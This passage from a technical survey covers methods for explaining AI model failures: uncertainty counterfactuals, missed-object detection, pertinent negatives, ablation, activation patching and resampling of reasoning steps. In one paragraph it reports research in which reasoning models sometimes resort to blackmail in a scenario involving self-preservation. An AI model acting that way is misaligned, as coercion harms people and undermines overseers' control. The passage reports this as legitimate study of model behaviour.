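Antorán, Bhatt and colleagues (2020), in *Getting a CLUE*, show what can go wrong when the gradient of uncertainty supplies the counterfactual directly. Their baseline takes one step in the direction that lowers the uncertainty H fastest:

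x′ = x − η∇H

The number η sets the step size. Applying this method to an ambiguous handwritten digit produced an image that looked like noise, but the classifier's uncertainty about it was low. The image gives little information about which part of the digit was unclear.

Their own method, CLUE, searches only among realistic inputs. It uses a generative model, which turns a short code z into an input g(z), and looks for the code that minimises

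H(g(z)) + d(g(z), x)

The first term is the uncertainty about the new input, and the second is its distance from the original. For the ambiguous digit, CLUE returned a plausible digit with a corrected lower part.

In a user study, machine learning students saw one input on which a classifier was uncertain and a similar one on which it was certain, then predicted whether the classifier would be certain about a third. Ten students answered 18 questions for each way of choosing the second input. They were right 82.2% of the time with CLUE, 62.2% with inputs that other people had chosen, 61.7% with random ones and 52.8% with the gradient step, which is close to guessing.

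This is strong evidence against taking a single gradient step, but not against using gradients in general, because CLUE also follows a gradient, in up to 35 small steps through the space of codes. The study did not test Integrated Gradients or other attributions of uncertainty to the original features. If CLUE's generative model is poor, it adds changes unrelated to the classifier's uncertainty.

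Researchers have since applied many attribution methods to uncertainty. *Explainable Uncertainty Estimation for Reliable Medical AI* (2026), for example, estimates uncertainty from how badly a network reconstructs an input, and treats each feature's reconstruction error as its share of the uncertainty. According to *No Single Metric Tells the Whole Story* (2026), most studies of such methods change the highest-ranked features and check whether the uncertainty changes, but the tests differ too much in their details to compare easily.

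Neither Artelt and colleagues' method nor Antorán and colleagues' CLUE requires the new answer to be correct. A confident prediction of any class satisfies the first method's constraint, r(x′) ≥ θ. CLUE can include a penalty for changing the prediction, but Antorán and colleagues set it to zero in their main experiments. Both methods therefore explain why the classifier gave no confident answer, but they don't explain why it failed to give the correct one.

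This distinction is easy to miss with language models. The same methods apply in principle if the surrounding program withholds answers below a confidence threshold. But there may be no explicit threshold if the model itself writes "I don't know", as Claude 3.5 Haiku did when its "can't answer" features were active. A researcher can explain why the model was uncertain or why it abstained instead of giving a particular answer, and these explanations may involve different parts of the prompt.

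### Objects that a detector missed

An object detector takes an image and returns boxes, each with a class label and a confidence score. The network usually produces many more candidate boxes, and the program discards those with low confidence and those that overlap a higher-scoring one. If it discards every candidate for a backpack, the output contains no backpack score to explain.

Petsiuk, Jain and colleagues (2020), in *Black-box Explanation of Object Detectors via Saliency Maps*, propose that the researcher supply the missing box. Their method, D-RISE, draws a box around the backpack, labels it "backpack" and gives it full confidence. It then hides random parts of the image and measures how close the detector comes to producing that box. The similarity between the supplied box t and a candidate j is

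s(t, j) = overlap × class similarity × objectness

The overlap is the area the two boxes share divided by the total area they cover. Class similarity compares their class probabilities, and objectness is the detector's confidence that the candidate contains any object. The score is the product of these three factors, so a low value for any one of them makes the score low. A candidate with an overlap of 0.5, a class similarity of 0.8 and an objectness of 0.3 scores 0.12.

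For each masked image, D-RISE keeps the score of the best candidate, then adds up the masks, weighted by these scores. If the best candidate scores 0.12 on average when the backpack's straps are visible and 0.02 when they are hidden, the straps get a high value on the resulting map, although 0.12 is far too low for a detection. Petsiuk and colleagues typically used 5,000 masks, which took 70 seconds per image for the detector YOLOv3 and 170 seconds for Faster R-CNN.

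In one example from Petsiuk and colleagues, the detector missed a backpack, but the map highlighted its straps. They suggest that the detector had learned the relevant features and probably failed at a later step, for instance when it removed overlapping boxes. The straps could also have been too weak as evidence to pass the confidence threshold. The list of discarded candidates might show which explanation is right, but the map does not. If a map shows no relevant region, Petsiuk and colleagues suggest that the detector never learned the features.

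When a detector misses an object, the candidates it discarded still had scores, and those scores have gradients. Petsiuk and colleagues say that gradient methods cannot explain a missed object because there is "no starting point to propagate from", but this is true only of the final output. Once a researcher supplies a box for the object, the similarity s for the best candidate is a single number that could serve as the attribution target, as long as the candidate's box overlaps the supplied one. Masking is one of several ways to use the supplied box.

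Masking has an advantage because the best candidate can differ from one masked image to the next, whereas a gradient is tied to the candidate that was best in the original image. On objects that YOLOv3 detected, the highest point of the D-RISE map lay inside the object's box 96.6% of the time, compared with 73.0% for the plain gradient. But this published comparison doesn't settle whether masking works better for missed objects, because it included none and the gradient explained only the class probability, not the location.

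A detector may also miss an object because of something else in the image, which a map of supporting evidence may not show. *BSED* (2023) therefore uses Shapley values, which average a region's effect over many combinations of the other regions and can be negative. When computed for the correct box, they can distinguish a general lack of support from a particular region that hinders detection.

Later work has measured explanations on missed objects directly. Chen, Liang and colleagues (2024), in *Interpreting Object-level Foundation Models via Visual Precision Search*, divide an image into about 100 regions and rank them. At each step, they choose the region that best makes the object detectable from the regions chosen so far and undetectable from the rest of the image. They score both conditions using the correct box and all the candidates, including those with low confidence.

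They tested this on Grounding DINO, a detector that finds objects from a text description. They used objects it had missed, three for each of the 80 classes in the MS COCO dataset and 534 from rare classes in LVIS. The main test reveals image regions in order of importance and measures how well the detector finds the object at each step. Their method scored 36.7% higher than earlier methods on MS COCO and 64.3% higher on LVIS.

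The researchers also test whether the detector finds the missed object when it sees only some of the regions. If it does, this shows that the object was recognisable and that the rest of the image prevented its detection, which a heat map cannot show. However, the search tries thousands of combinations, guided by the correct box, so some may work by accident. Hiding the same regions in a similar photograph would help to check this. The method also needs confidence scores for the candidates, which detectors that write their boxes as text may not provide.

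### Explanations from what is absent

An output may be missing because something is missing from the input. In *Explanations based on the Missing*, Dhurandhar, Chen and colleagues (2018) borrow the term "pertinent negative" from medicine for a feature whose absence is necessary for a decision. For example, cough, cold and fever could indicate either flu or pneumonia. If the patient has no sputum or chills, a doctor will probably diagnose flu, so those two absent symptoms are pertinent negatives.

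Gradient × input always assigns zero to a feature whose value is zero. Suppose a program diagnoses flu rather than pneumonia when f = 2 · fever − 3 · sputum is positive, and a patient has a fever (1) but no sputum (0). The output is 2, and gradient × input assigns 2 to fever and 0 to sputum. Integrated Gradients with a baseline of zero does the same. Yet adding sputum would lower f to −1 and change the diagnosis to pneumonia. If the baseline is instead a patient with both symptoms, Integrated Gradients assigns 0 to fever and 3 to the absence of sputum.

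Dhurandhar and colleagues search for pertinent negatives without choosing such a baseline. They look for the smallest addition δ to an input x that changes the predicted class, by minimising

c · max(s(original) − s(best other), −κ) + β‖δ‖₁ + ‖δ‖² + γ‖x + δ − A(x + δ)‖²

The first term falls as some other class's score overtakes the original class's, and κ sets how large a lead is enough. The next two terms keep the addition small. In the last term, A is a network trained to reproduce realistic inputs, so a large difference between x + δ and A(x + δ) suggests that the altered input looks unnatural. For an image of a handwritten 3, the search found a short line at the top that would have turned it into a 5.

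A pertinent negative is something whose absence supports the decision, such as a missing line that supports reading a digit as a 3. By contrast, a negative attribution score usually belongs to something that is present and counts against the decision.

For a blank reply, the equivalent would be the shortest addition to the prompt that produces an answer. This would suit a prompt that lacks an instruction, but not the coding prompts that ended with closing marks, because the marks were the apparent cause and had to be removed. A search that can only add text might find a sentence that produces an answer despite the marks, and a developer could wrongly conclude that the prompt failed because it lacked that sentence.

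### Supplying the missing output

All these methods compare the actual output with an alternative that did not appear. For a blank reply or a missed object, the researcher supplies the alternative as a word or a box. The searches by Artelt and colleagues and by Dhurandhar and colleagues automatically choose whichever acceptable alternative requires the smallest change to the input. The choice of alternative can greatly affect the explanation. A handwritten 3 may need one line to become a 5 and different lines to become an 8, so the explanation of why it is "not a 5" will not explain why it is "not an 8".

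One objection to supplying the box of a missed object is that the explanation then assumes the answer. A researcher who supplies a backpack box will get a map of whatever looks most like a backpack, even if the detector was not close to detecting one. The map could then make a complete failure look like a near miss.

The usual reply is that every "why not" question names or implies an alternative. Someone who asks why a bank refused a loan wants to know what would have led it to approve the loan. Specifying the alternative makes the question explicit but does not guarantee a useful explanation, since the best candidate box may score almost zero, or the search may find no small change that produces the alternative.

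The reply justifies the method, but the objection is still a good reason for a control. A researcher can supply a box for an object not in the photograph, or compare the explanation for the stop token with the one for an irrelevant first word. If the explanations look much the same, they probably have little to do with the missing output. Reporting the similarity scores alongside the map would also help distinguish outputs the model nearly produced from those it was far from producing.

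The reply works less well when nobody knows what the output should have been. No single next sentence was correct for the research agent that stopped after four turns, and a classifier may withhold a diagnosis that no doctor can make either. A researcher can still explain the classifier's low certainty but has no correct diagnosis to compare it with, and withholding an answer may have been right.

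## Perturbation and ablation as alternatives

Gradient methods need a number that changes smoothly with the input. Perturbation methods change something by a finite amount, run the model again and record what happens. The result need not be differentiable, so it can be any event a program can detect, such as a loop, an early stop or a failed unit test. Ablation is perturbation that removes or neutralises part of the input or part of the model.

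A finite change can also show effects that a gradient does not. Under greedy decoding, for example, the failure rate has no useful gradient, but deleting a sentence from the prompt may turn a failed answer into a correct one.

### Removing or replacing input tokens

The simplest experiment is to remove parts of the prompt. In the procedure that Bau Lab teaches, a researcher notes the probability p of the output, removes or masks token i, runs the model again to get a new probability p(i), and gives the token the score p − p(i). For a failed run, the researcher can use the failure rate instead of the probability. If a model loops in 60% of runs with a sentence in the prompt and in 20% without it, the sentence scores 40 percentage points. Tan and colleagues run this kind of experiment by masking blamed tokens, and D-RISE does so by masking image regions.

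Replacing text can be more informative than removing it. In *Feedback That Backfires*, Gumaan (2026) studied why agents repeat a tool call that has just failed. The program around an agent normally adds the failed call and its error message to the transcript, then asks the model to continue. Gumaan tested six models with 135 million to 1.7 billion parameters and found that this record made all of them more likely to repeat the call. Among four candidate actions, the failed call's share of the probability rose from 6% before the attempt to 54% after.

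To separate the influence of the call from that of the error message, Gumaan also tried a neutral reply that did not reveal whether the call had worked. The increase in log-probability is then the sum of two effects:

copying effect = log p(call | call and neutral reply) − log p(call | no record)

message effect = log p(call | call and error message) − log p(call | call and neutral reply)

The copying effect accounted for 83% of the increase. The models were mostly repeating text they could see, and the error message did little to stop them. Replacing the call with a description of what went wrong removed 76% of the increase.

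Deleting the whole record was the worst remedy for repetition when the agents chose their own actions. Exact repeats became 2.6 times as common because the model returned to the same context that had produced the failed call. The probability tests could not have shown this, because Gumaan wrote their failed calls by altering correct ones, and greedy decoding never produced those calls before the failure was on record. Deletion can therefore help with a failure that a researcher planted but make repetition worse when the model produced the failure itself.

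### Ablating a component

To ablate an attention head or a neuron, a researcher has to put some value in place of its output. Miller, Chughtai and Saunders (2024), in *Transformer Circuit Faithfulness Metrics Are Not Robust*, describe four common choices:

| Ablation | Replacement value |
|---|---|
| Zero | Zero |
| Mean | The component's average over a set of prompts |
| Resample | The component's value on another prompt |
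| Noise | The component's value after random noise is added to the token embeddings |

Zero ablation removes everything a component contributes, including the part that is the same across prompts. Mean and resample ablation keep that part and remove only what varies.

This difference can distinguish the cause of a loop from a component that merely supports it. In the earlier example, component A added 5 to the logit of a repeated word in all text, B added 3 only in the failed run, and other influences subtracted 6. Setting either component to zero ended the loop. Mean ablation instead replaces a component's output with its average over normal runs. Replacing A this way leaves its contribution at 5, so the loop continues, while replacing B removes its contribution and ends the loop, which identifies B as the cause. The average has to come from successful runs, because an average over similar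 failed runs would leave B's contribution in place.

### Patching in both directions

Activation patching is resample ablation with a carefully chosen partner, usually a similar prompt on which the model behaves differently. Heimersheim and Nanda (2024), in *How to use and interpret activation patching*, stress that the direction of copying matters:

- **From the successful run into the failed one.** If the failure disappears, the copied values were sufficient to restore the correct behaviour.
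- **From the failed run into the successful one.** If the model now fails, the values that were overwritten were necessary for the correct behaviour.

Suppose a correct answer needs two components, A and B, and both go wrong in the failed run. Copying just one good value into the failed run does not fix it, because the other component is still wrong. But copying either bad value into the successful run breaks it, so copying in this direction finds both components.

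The result is reversed if either component alone is enough for a correct answer. Copying one good value into the failed run then restores the answer, while copying one bad value into the successful run changes nothing. In either case, a researcher who patches in only one direction could conclude that neither component matters.

Copying values from the successful run also tends to favour late components, because a value from a late layer already reflects the correct computation in earlier layers. If copying it restores the answer, the correct information had reached that layer in the successful run, but the error in the failed run may have occurred much earlier.

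*Attention Deficits in Language Models* (2026) applied patching to real errors, copying the output of each attention layer and MLP from a run in which the model would be correct into one in which it erred. The models had to report a value stated earlier in the text, and they often failed when it was far back. In three model families, late attention layers restored the correct answer and late MLPs worked against it. Restating the values every 128 tokens raised a Qwen model's accuracy in one long-distance condition from 0% to 99.8%, which supported the view that distance was the problem.

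Some of the errors in that study were not wrong values at all, because the model had stopped producing anything that looked like an answer. Patching scores can be misleading in such cases. A common score is the share of the gap that a patch closes:

R = (patched − failed) / (successful − failed)

Each term is the right answer's logit minus the wrong answer's. Suppose this difference is −2 in the failed run and 2 in the successful one. A patch that removes the model's preference between the two answers gives a difference of 0, so R is 50%, even though the model may now be writing nonsense. *Test, then Route* (2026) guards against this by counting a changed answer only if the two candidate answers still have a combined probability of at least 30%.

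### Resampling a reasoning step

For reasoning models, a sentence is often a more useful unit than a neuron or a token. Bogdan, Macar and colleagues (2025), in *Thought Anchors*, measure a sentence's importance by letting the model write something else in its place. They cut the reasoning just before the sentence, sample 100 continuations and record the final answers. They then keep the sentence, sample another 100 continuations from that point, and compare the two sets of answers:

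importance = KL(answers with a different sentence ‖ answers with the original sentence)

The model often restates the same thought in other words, which would hide the sentence's effect. The comparison therefore uses only continuations whose new sentence differs enough in meaning from the original.

In one example, a model had to find how many binary digits are needed for the base-16 number 66666. It first reasoned that five digits of four bits each make 20 bits, overlooking a leading zero. From sentences 6 to 12, the chance of a correct final answer fell steadily. In sentence 13, the model decided to convert the number to decimal, and the chance rose sharply. Forcing the model to answer immediately after each sentence would have missed this rise, because the model needed many more steps to get from that decision to the correct answer.

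Across 20 reasoning traces, sentences that made a plan or reconsidered an earlier step had more influence than those that recalled facts or did calculations. Half of the traces ended in a wrong answer, but Bogdan and colleagues chose problems that the model solved in 25% to 75% of attempts. If it had failed every time, resampling could still have shown which wrong answer a sentence favoured, but not which sentence turned success into failure.

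The same procedure could work for runs that never finish if "no answer within the limit" counts as an outcome. Resampling before and after each sentence would then show where the chance of finishing fell sharply. None of the published traces was chosen for this purpose.

A removed idea may also return several sentences later. In *Thought Branches*, Macar, Bogdan and colleagues (2025) therefore keep resampling whenever a similar sentence reappears, and call the number of interventions needed to eliminate the idea its resilience. They then measure the effect on the outcome using only the runs where the idea is absent. By this measure, planning sentences mattered more than statements about self-preservation in a scenario where reasoning models sometimes resort to blackmail. The simpler measure had given all types of sentence about the same importance.

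Macar and colleagues also compared handwritten insertions with sentences the model generated. To insert a doubt, for example, they sampled many next sentences from the model and chose one that expressed doubt. The model's own sentences changed the final decision much more than the handwritten ones, which mostly had little effect. So if a developer writes "I should stop here" into a wandering run and the model carries on, the same thought might still have ended the run if the model had produced it.

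Researchers can also move reasoning between prompts, much as activation patching moves internal values. Macar and colleagues gave a model multiple-choice questions with a hint favouring a wrong answer. They took reasoning that had led to the wrong answer without mentioning the hint, and added increasingly long portions of it after the same question without the hint. Across 40 questions, the wrong answer usually became gradually more common as the portion grew. The failure built up across the reasoning, so a search for a single decisive step would have found little.

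### How many runs a result needs

Sampling makes all these comparisons uncertain. Suppose a model fails in 30 of 50 runs, and in 18 of 50 after a researcher ablates one component. The failure rate falls from 60% to 36%, a drop of 24 percentage points. The standard error of the difference is

√(0.60 × 0.40 / 50 + 0.36 × 0.64 / 50) ≈ 0.097

or 9.7 points. Multiplying by 1.96 gives a margin of about 19 points, so the 95% interval runs from about 5 to 43 points. The ablation probably helps, but it might prevent almost no failures or most of them. Halving the margin would take four times as many runs.

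Using the same 50 prompts for both conditions can narrow the interval, because it removes the variation in difficulty between prompts from the comparison. If the ablation fixes 14 of the failures and causes 2 new ones, which also leaves 18 failures, the interval runs from about 10 to 38 points.

The uncertainty grows when a researcher tests many components. If none of 200 components had any effect, about ten would fall outside a 95% interval by chance, and about five of those would seem to reduce failures. The best result of the 200 is also likely to overstate the real effect. A promising component therefore needs a second test on new runs.

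The larger obstacle is cost. Testing 200 components with 50 runs of 2,000 tokens each requires

200 × 50 × 2,000 = 20 million tokens

not counting the runs without an ablation. Testing each of the 1,024 attention heads in Llama 3.1 8B would take about 102 million tokens. Resampling is also expensive. The traces that Bogdan and colleagues studied averaged 144 sentences and 4,208 tokens. With 100 continuations per sentence, each covering half the trace on average, one trace would need about 30 million tokens.

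Scoring a stored answer takes much less compute than generating new ones. The model can process all 2,000 tokens of a finished run in one forward pass, so scoring it under 200 ablations would require processing only 400,000 tokens. But the score of a stored answer doesn't measure how often the ablated model fails, since it might fail just as often in different words.

A compromise is to rank the components with attribution patching and then ablate only the top ten. At 200 runs per component, this takes 4 million tokens and gives a margin of error of about 10 points instead of 19, but the top ten may omit a component whose gradient has vanished or cancelled.

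### Cheaper estimates of ablation

*Learning to Attribute with Attention* (Cohen-Wang, Chuang and Madry, 2025) introduces AT2, a method that predicts the effect of removing part of the input without removing it. AT2 computes a weighted sum of each head's attention to a source, such as a word or sentence. It learns a weight for each head by removing random halves of the sources from 2,000 training examples and measuring how the probability of the model's response changes. Training takes about as much compute as 64,000 forward passes. Scoring a new response then takes less than half the time of one forward pass and about an eighth of the time of one backward pass.

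Two measures compared AT2's predictions with the effects of actually removing sources. The first was how far the response's log-probability fell after the five highest-scoring sources were removed. The second was the rank correlation between the predicted and actual effects of many random removals. AT2 performed about as well as methods that use at least 32 ablations for every response, and consistently better than the plain gradient. The comparison did not include Integrated Gradients or layer-wise relevance propagation, so it does not show that AT2 beats the best methods that use a backward pass.

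Cohen-Wang and colleagues tested AT2 on summaries, answers to questions and the reasoning behind answers. Some responses must have been wrong, but the team did not analyse failures separately. The most relevant result comes from HotpotQA, where most passages in each prompt are distractions. Keeping only the passages that AT2 scored highest improved the answers. Nothing comparable exists for loops or blank replies, and the weights AT2 learned on ordinary responses might not suit a run where attention has concentrated on repeated text.

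### Learned masks

Another approach learns which components to keep. Arora, Acharya and colleagues (2026), in *Matryoshka Attribution*, give each component a score S and convert it into a weight α between 0 and 1. The component's value then becomes a mixture of its own value and its value on a contrasting prompt:

mixed value = α × own value + (1 − α) × value on the other prompt

At each training step, the method randomly chooses a number k and sets

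α = σ(S + c)

where σ is a function that squeezes any number into the range from 0 to 1, and c is a constant chosen so that the weights sum to k. The method then adjusts the scores by gradient descent so that the model keeps its original answer. Because k varies from step to step, the same scores have to work for small and large sets of components, which produces a single ranking.

Learned masks build on gradients more than they replace them. The gradient at the first training step is provably equivalent to gradient × input, calculated at the mixed values. Later steps let the method account for the effects of changing many components together.

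Matryoshka Attribution leads the public ranking for MIB, the circuit benchmark described earlier, with an average score of 5.6 compared with 1.95 for the runner-up. The score is hard to interpret because a circuit that matched the full model at every size would score only about 1. Higher scores mean that the circuits give the original answer a larger lead than the full model does. The researchers therefore added a measure that checks only which answer leads and gives more weight to small circuits. On that measure, their method ranked first or close behind Integrated Gradients.

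Each of these tasks compares two known next tokens, so none involves a failed run. A separate version of the method attributes a change in behaviour to differences between two versions of a model's weights. It can learn from a score for complete answers, and the score need not have a gradient. The published tests include refusals but no loops or unfinished runs. A developer whose model began looping after an update could in principle use this version to compare the old and new weights. But like GRPO, it learns nothing from a group of answers that all receive the same score.

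### Limits of finite changes

Removing a token can leave an ungrammatical sentence, and setting an internal value to zero may create a state that never occurs in normal use. If the model then fails, it may be reacting to an input unlike anything in its training. Plausible replacement words and mean or resample ablation reduce this problem but do not eliminate it. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) points out that a value from a successful run may be incompatible with the context of the failed one. Gradient methods have this problem too, since the points on an Integrated Gradients path usually correspond to no real text.

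The replacement value can also change the result. Miller and colleagues re-examined the circuit for identifying indirect objects in GPT-2 small, which had scored 87% in the original study. Reasonable changes to the test gave scores above 100% or below 0%. Resample ablation gave lower scores than mean ablation, and ablating connections gave higher scores than ablating whole components.

The kind of ablation used can change whether a connection seems important. In a tiny model built to calculate the proportion of x's in a text, one connection carried only the positions of the tokens. It seemed essential under zero ablation, which destroyed this information, but irrelevant under resample ablation, which left it unchanged because positions are the same in every text. Both results are right, because zero ablation tests everything the model needs, while resample ablation tests only what depends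 on the particular input. Researchers studying failures should therefore state the replacement value and check whether the main result holds with a different one.

Some failures have several sufficient causes. If two sentences in a prompt can each trigger an early stop, removing either one changes nothing, so both seem harmless. Self-repair can hide a component's effect in a similar way. Testing every pair among 200 components would find such cases, but testing all 19,900 pairs would take about 2 billion tokens. Removing random halves of the prompt takes less compute. Both sentences are absent in a quarter of these trials, so a researcher could notice that the early stops disappear only then. This works less well inside a model, where removing half of the components would destroy most abilities. Patching from the failed run into a successful one is often better there, since each cause alone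 can make the successful run fail.

Patching requires a successful run on a similar prompt, which is often unavailable for real failures. A successful sample from the same prompt is a poor substitute, because the two runs have identical internal values until they choose different tokens, so patching before that point does nothing. After that point the texts differ, and position 500 in one run may have no counterpart in the other. Resampling suits this case better because it tests the tokens where the runs diverge. When no pair exists, *reward-lens* (2026), a software library for interpreting reward models, uses zero ablation but warns that it creates unusual internal values. Substituting an average over successful runs on other prompts would usually disturb the model less.

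An intervention can also replace one failure with another. *Where Do Reasoning Models Refuse?* (2025) reports that after one change to the internal values of GPT-OSS-20B, the share of unfinished runs rose from 2.4% to 39.9%. In the earlier example, 12 fewer failures would be no improvement if the check detected only loops and those 12 runs now ended in blank replies. A researcher should record every outcome, including new kinds of failure, and compare the chosen ablation with random ones, because random changes also stopped some loops in the experiments on single neurons.

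The software used for the intervention can also cause failures. *A Capitulation Direction Emerges With Scale and Is Causally Load-Bearing* (2026) reports that Llama 3.1 8B fell into repetition loops in 13% of runs in a program that allows changes to internal values, compared with less than 1% in the usual program with the same weights. The loops occurred with and without the ablation, so they did not bias the comparison. The unmodified model has to run in the same program as the ablated one, because otherwise the loops might be blamed on the ablation. *Semantic Gravity Wells* (2026) includes a similar check for patching, which confirms that a run with no values replaced gives exactly the original probability.

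### Choosing a method by type of failure

The table compares the methods for the main types of failure, assuming the researcher has access to the model's internals. Without that access, the researcher can only change the input or resample.

| Failure | Gradient of one score | Contrast with a better output | Patching between runs | Ablation, input changes or resampling |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Definite wrong answer | Fast, but also credits evidence that supports every answer | Usually the best start if one token would correct the answer | Strong if a similar prompt succeeds | Confirms which words or components matter |
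| Repetition loop | Finds the copied text, but often not why the loop began | Useful where the second copy starts | Most useful before the loop begins | Measures how often a change prevents the loop |
| Immediate stop | Traces the stop token directly to the prompt | Needs a plausible first word | Works well if a small change to the prompt produces an answer | Deleting a suspected cause is cheap |
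| Abstention | Explains the phrase or the low confidence | Needs the answer that should have appeared | Can compare known and unknown cases | Shows which changes lead to an answer, right or wrong |
| Missed object | Needs a box supplied by the researcher | Compares the image with the missing box | Possible with a similar image in which the detector finds the object | Masking works even if the best candidate changes |
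| Run that wanders to the limit | Covers one step at a time | Useful only where the answer could have ended | Difficult because positions do not match | Resampling can show where finishing became unlikely |
| Failure on every attempt | May still explain individual tokens | Needs an answer the model never gives | Needs success on a different prompt | Requires a change large enough to produce some successes |

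The methods often work best in combination. When a model stops immediately, a gradient may point to a few words in the prompt, and a researcher can test their effect by deleting them and rerunning the model once with greedy decoding. If the output instead wanders for thousands of tokens, resampling can narrow the search to a few sentences before the researcher applies contrastive attribution.
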